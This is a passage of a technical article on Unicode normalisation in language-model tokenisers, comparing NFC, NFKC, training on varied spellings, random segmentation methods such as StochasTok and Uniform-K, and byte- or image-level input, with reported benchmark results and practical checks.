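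When a filter blocks a request, Anthropic's service may pass it to a less capable model, which can answer it, so the user may not see a refusal. If this happened to only one of two equivalent prompts, both might get answers, but from different models. Researchers who compare encodings on such a service therefore need to record whether the user got an answer, which model replied and whether a filter intervened.

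## Whether to normalise, and the other remedies

A developer who wants a model to treat canonically equivalent prompts alike can convert them all to NFC before tokenisation. The model then receives the same tokens for every spelling, so it no longer matters what it has learned about each. The other remedies keep the text as it is, and change either the model's training or the units it reads. The table compares them:

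| Remedy | Do equivalent prompts always give the model the same input? | Can the model tell which spelling the user sent? |
|---|---|---|
| Converting text to NFC | Yes | No |
| Converting text to NFKC | Yes | No |
| Training on several spellings | No | Yes |
| Splitting words at random in training | No | Yes |
| Keeping marks with their letters | No | Yes |
| Reading single bytes | No | Yes |
| Reading text as an image | Only if the images are identical | Usually not |

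### The case for NFC

NFD would give the same guarantee, but most text is already in NFC, so normalising to NFC changes less of it. The World Wide Web Consortium also recommends NFC for all web content, as Whistler notes.

Checking whether a text is in NFC is fast. Unicode's data tables mark every character Yes, No or Maybe for this check. The Kelvin sign is marked No, because NFC always replaces it, and the combining acute accent is marked Maybe, because it may combine with the letter before it. If every character is marked Yes and the combining marks are in canonical order, the text is already in NFC. Text that uses only the code points U+0000 to U+00FF, which include most French, German and Spanish letters, never needs changing.

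*Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) timed Hugging Face's library on conversations of 100,000 tokens. With Qwen 3's tokeniser, which applies NFC, the library took 93 to 99 milliseconds on one processor core, and the NFC step accounted for only part of that time.

Normalisation can add more time in software built for speed. The fast encoder that Zhang and Cao use has a shortcut for ordinary text, but a single special token or character that the normaliser would change makes it process the whole text by a slower method. Four of 20 English web documents, each a million characters long, needed the slower method and took about ten times as long as the rest.

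NFC also makes it harder to reuse the tokens of earlier messages, because an accent at the start of new text can change the last letter of the old text. Zhang and Cao's system handles this by re-encoding the new text together with a short piece of the old. This takes about 2 milliseconds per turn and produces the same tokens as encoding the full text.

A developer who also normalises the training text avoids using two vocabulary entries for one letter. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) estimated how much such duplicates harm training. They copied all 16,000 tokens in a vocabulary and replaced each token in the training text with one of its two copies, chosen at random. The resulting model needed about 17 per cent more data to predict text as well as a model without duplicates.

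Canonically equivalent duplicates must do far less harm than this, because they make up a small part of any vocabulary. Schäfer and colleagues found that prediction error rose roughly in line with the share of tokens they duplicated. If 1 per cent of tokens had a duplicate, the harm would be about a hundredth of that from duplicating every token. Avoiding this harm is therefore a minor benefit of NFC, and the main one is equal treatment.

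### Objections to NFC

The most practical objection to normalising is that a model cannot copy a decomposed file name exactly if it receives only the composed form. A coding agent has the same problem when it uses an editing tool to replace a line of code that contains a decomposed letter.

The surrounding software can solve most such cases. A file tool can convert both the requested name and the stored names to NFC, find the match and open the file under its stored name. An editing tool needs a record of where each piece of normalised text came from. A tokeniser in the repository of Open Se Cura, a project hosted by Google, keeps this record by linking every token to its byte range in the original input, even after NFC normalisation.

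Neither method works if a folder contains two files whose names differ only in their Unicode spelling, or if the user is asking about the code points. The application can then write the accent as an escape sequence, such as `cafe\u0301`, which no normal form changes because it contains only ASCII characters. The Unicode Consortium points out that HTML character references survive normalisation for the same reason.

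NFC also removes the visible difference between U+FA19 and 神. An application can preserve this difference by first converting U+FA19 to a variation sequence, which NFC leaves intact. A tokeniser without a normaliser keeps the difference without this extra step.

Some also complain that NFC puts Arabic marks in an unusual order. This does not change the meaning, and Altıntaş and Raffel found NFC helpful even in Arabic. A developer who prefers the usual order could make the tokeniser put the shadda first. The Unicode Consortium lets display software do this internally, provided that it reorders the combining classes without merging or splitting them. Each group of equivalent strings would still have one spelling, though the developer could not call the result NFC.

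Two programs may also use different versions of Unicode. Since version 4.1, normalising a string gives the same result in every version that contains all its characters, so only newly added characters can cause disagreement. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and Cao encoded 3.8 billion web documents with 11 tokenisers each, using both a fast encoder and Hugging Face's library. The results differed in 558 of 41.8 billion cases, or about one in 75 million. Each of the 554 differences they recorded came from a rare character that the two programs' Unicode tables treated differently. When they gave the fast encoder the library's tables, all the results matched.

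Some of the 554 differences came from the tables that classify characters as letters or marks. The pre-tokeniser uses these tables with or without NFC, so removing the normaliser would not remove the dependence on Unicode versions. Developers can avoid the problem by distributing the tables with the model, as SentencePiece does with its replacement rules.

### Models trained without a normaliser

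Developers can add NFC normalisation to an existing model without retraining it. Prompts already in NFC keep their tokens, and other prompts get the tokens of their NFC form. For French this should help or make no difference, because composed letters are far more common in the model's training data than decomposed ones.

Converting input to NFC is less certain to help where the training text was often not in NFC. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of fully marked Arabic questions correctly when the marks are in their usual order and 70 per cent when they are in NFC order. Converting all input to NFC would make the two scores equal by lowering the first to 70 per cent. The developer should therefore measure accuracy on both forms first, and may do better to convert all input to the form that was more common in training.

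Adding NFC at this stage also leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so any tokens for decomposed letters stay in the embedding table. The tokeniser no longer produces them when it encodes text, but the model can still generate them in its replies.

Retraining with normalised text avoids these problems but costs far more. Few developers would retrain for this reason alone, so the decision about whether to normalise usually has to wait for the next model. That decision then lasts a long time, because every fine-tuned version of a model inherits its tokeniser, as Altıntaş and Raffel note.

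### NFC or NFKC

The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, such as user names, especially where security matters. NFKC is the wrong choice for a chatbot's input because it can change the meaning of the text. If a user asks the model to double "1½ cups of flour", NFC leaves the ½ unchanged, but NFKC replaces it with a 1, a fraction slash and a 2. The model then receives "11⁄2 cups", which reads as eleven halves, and doubling that gives 11 cups instead of 3.

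NFC is the wrong choice for a word filter. Suppose a forum blocks posts containing "casino", and someone writes it in full-width letters as "ｃａｓｉｎｏ". NFC keeps the full-width letters, so the filter finds no match. NFKC converts them to ordinary letters, so the filter blocks the post.

A developer can use both forms by giving the model the NFC text and the filter a temporary NFKC copy. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans up scanned books, takes this approach. It publishes the text in NFC and uses NFKC only to decide whether two passages are the same. It never stores the NFKC version or shows it to users.

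NFKC can also make text much longer. The Arabic character ﷺ (U+FDFA), a blessing written as a single symbol, expands from three bytes to 33. NFC never makes UTF-8 text more than three times as long. Software that limits prompt length should therefore measure it after normalising.

A model whose tokeniser applies NFKC, such as XGLM, also cannot reliably reproduce what the user wrote.

### Training on several spellings

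A developer can also add variation instead of removing it, by replacing some letters in the training text with randomly chosen equivalent spellings. Training then exposes the model to both forms of é in the same contexts, so it can learn that they are interchangeable. If the spelling is chosen separately for each letter, the text will also contain mixed spellings, such as those the Vietnamese keyboard in Windows produces.

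No published study appears to have tried this with canonically equivalent spellings, but the experiment by Schäfer and colleagues comes close, because their model learned from two interchangeable copies of every token. The embeddings of the two copies became similar, scoring about 0.8 out of 1 on average and higher for common tokens.

The model also transferred what it learned from one copy of a token to the other. Schäfer and colleagues trained it further on a set of language tasks, using only the first copy of each token and keeping the embeddings fixed. It then scored 71 per cent on average with either copy, compared with 72 per cent for a model without duplicates.

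Decomposed text may be harder to learn from because its tokens do not correspond one to one with those of composed text. The two copies in the experiment were also equally common, so a model trained on few decomposed letters might learn less about them. Training on several spellings makes a model more likely to treat them the same way and preserves the information needed for exact copying, but it does not guarantee the same answer for each.

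### Random segmentation in training

Several methods vary the tokens in training without changing the text. At each merge step, *BPE-Dropout* (2019) ignores each available merge with a fixed probability, usually 0.1, so the same word can have different tokens each time it occurs. After training, the tokeniser applies all its merges as usual.

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that starts from the finished tokens. A program picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same text. It repeats this a set number of times, by default once for every ten tokens. In the worked example, it could split café (259) into caf and é (258, 257), and then split caf into ca and f (256, 102).

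StochasTok uses only existing tokens, so developers can apply it to a model they have already trained. BPE-dropout, by contrast, can produce tokens missing from the final vocabulary. Sims and colleagues trained a small model normally for 30,000 steps and then with StochasTok for 2,000 more. After fine-tuning, it was almost perfect at word games such as finding the word with the most n's. Models without the extra training could not master these games.

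They also gave two models the same sentence opening in six different segmentations. The StochasTok model continued it with the same words in five of the six, while the ordinary model's continuations varied and some were nonsense.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, measured the benefit with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on similar word games. They also designed a method called Uniform-K, which gives every possible segmentation with a given number of splits the same chance. StochasTok cannot reach some of these, because it always splits one token into two. The table shows the model's accuracy with the usual tokens and the change when the test questions were split at random:

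| Segmentation in fine-tuning | Usual tokens | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok, 0.1 splits per token | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok, 0.5 splits per token | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Uniform-K, 0.1 splits per token | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| Uniform-K, 0.5 splits per token | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

When the researchers searched for the most harmful segmentation of each question, accuracy fell to 6.1 per cent for the ordinary model but only to 69.6 per cent with Uniform-K.

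The method also had some effect without any training. Steger and colleagues put ten solved examples in the prompt of a larger Llama model. When they split the examples at random, the model's accuracy on randomly split word games rose from 72.3 to 80.7 per cent. On six more general tests, its accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +3.9 points.

Random segmentation can reduce accuracy on ordinary text if a developer uses it heavily from the start of training. With 0.5 splits per token, a small model's score on a set of school science questions fell from 37.8 to 33.0 per cent. Sims and colleagues saw no such loss with 0.1 splits per token.

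All these results concern different ways of splitting the same byte sequence into tokens. Random splitting never changes the bytes, so a model cannot learn from it that a composed and a decomposed é are the same letter.

Steger and colleagues' *TokSuite* results suggest that the benefit may not extend to changed characters. When given the usual tokens, the small model trained on random splits scored 36.2 per cent overall, slightly less than the 37.5 per cent scored by the model trained without random splits. Both scores are low, so this is weak evidence. Training on random splits might still help a model cope with the unfamiliar pieces of a decomposed word, but this is untested.

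### Changing the units that a model reads

*BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025) replaces UTF-8 bytes with an encoding that represents each code point as two starting tokens. The first gives the code point's block, such as Latin letters, and the second its position in that block. Merges may join these two tokens, or join whole characters, but may not combine one character with part of the next.

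Their pre-tokeniser cuts text where the script or the type of character changes. Letters and marks count as one type, and a combining accent stays with the letters on both sides of it, so the decomposed résumé remains in one chunk. For Hindi, the method used 0.32 tokens per character, compared with 0.51 for a byte-level tokeniser with GPT-4's pattern. A byte-level tokeniser with GPT-4o's pattern, which also keeps marks with their letters, did equally well.

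The composed spelling of café still starts as eight tokens and the decomposed spelling as ten. Keeping marks with their letters may make a decomposed word easier to learn, but Land and Arnett trained no language models, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown.

Models that read single bytes still receive different input for canonically equivalent strings, but only the bytes of the affected letters differ. These models also need more computation for the same text. In *TokSuite*, the 100 billion training tokens covered roughly 100 gigabytes of text with the byte-level ByT5 tokeniser and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. The ByT5 model was still among the most robust to the benchmark's changes, though none of these replaced text with a canonically equivalent string.

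A model that reads text as an image receives the same input for both spellings if the software draws them identically. Unicode intends equivalent strings to look the same, but a font may place a separate accent slightly differently from a built-in one. Such a model would also confuse the Latin K with the Cyrillic К if the font draws them identically, and might distinguish U+FA19 from its canonical equivalent, 神.

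### What developers, evaluators and users can check

Developers can test a normaliser with NormalizationTest.txt, the Unicode Consortium's file of examples and their correct results. They should also compare the token IDs from each inference engine with those from the original tokeniser. Comparing only the decoded text can miss errors, because different token sequences can decode to the same string. Zhang and Cao found that fastokens, a tool that reuses earlier tokens, returned wrong IDs for 78 of 279 requests. The test prompts should include complete conversations, and developers should test any separate filter in the same way.

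Evaluators should first count how many of their prompts differ between NFC and NFD. *The African Language Tax* proposes comparing token counts in the two forms for Amharic and Tigrinya. But Unicode has no canonical decompositions for the syllables of their script, so ordinary text would be identical in both forms, and the comparison would show no effect for any tokeniser.

Moe and Roald consider NFC suitable for comparing replies with correct answers in most research. Evaluators should keep the original reply in case the choice of code points matters later. The token-counting tool in *The African Language Tax* saves the tokeniser's version and settings with every run so others can repeat the test.

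Users can normalise their own text before sending it, for example with `unicodedata.normalize("NFC", text)` in Python. Someone who does not program can retype an accented word on a keyboard that produces composed letters and see whether the answer changes. Replies also vary by chance, so sending each version several times makes the comparison more reliable.

### What normalisation cannot repair

Some letters that seem to have accents have no decomposition. Gorman and Pinter cite the Polish ł and the Scandinavian ø. If someone types an ordinary l and adds a combining stroke, the result may look like ł, but no normal form will convert it to ł. The normal forms also don't replace a Cyrillic а in a Latin word, delete a zero-width space or restore a missing accent.

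Merging more kinds of similar text can do harm, because the differences can carry information that the model uses. When Schäfer and colleagues merged tokens that differ only in capitals, spaces or plural endings, such as "now" and "Now", the model's predictions became considerably worse.

Normalisation also cannot make up for a lack of training text. Converting a Yorùbá speaker's messages to NFC gives canonically equivalent spellings the same tokens, but if the model was trained on little Yorùbá, its answers may still be poor.
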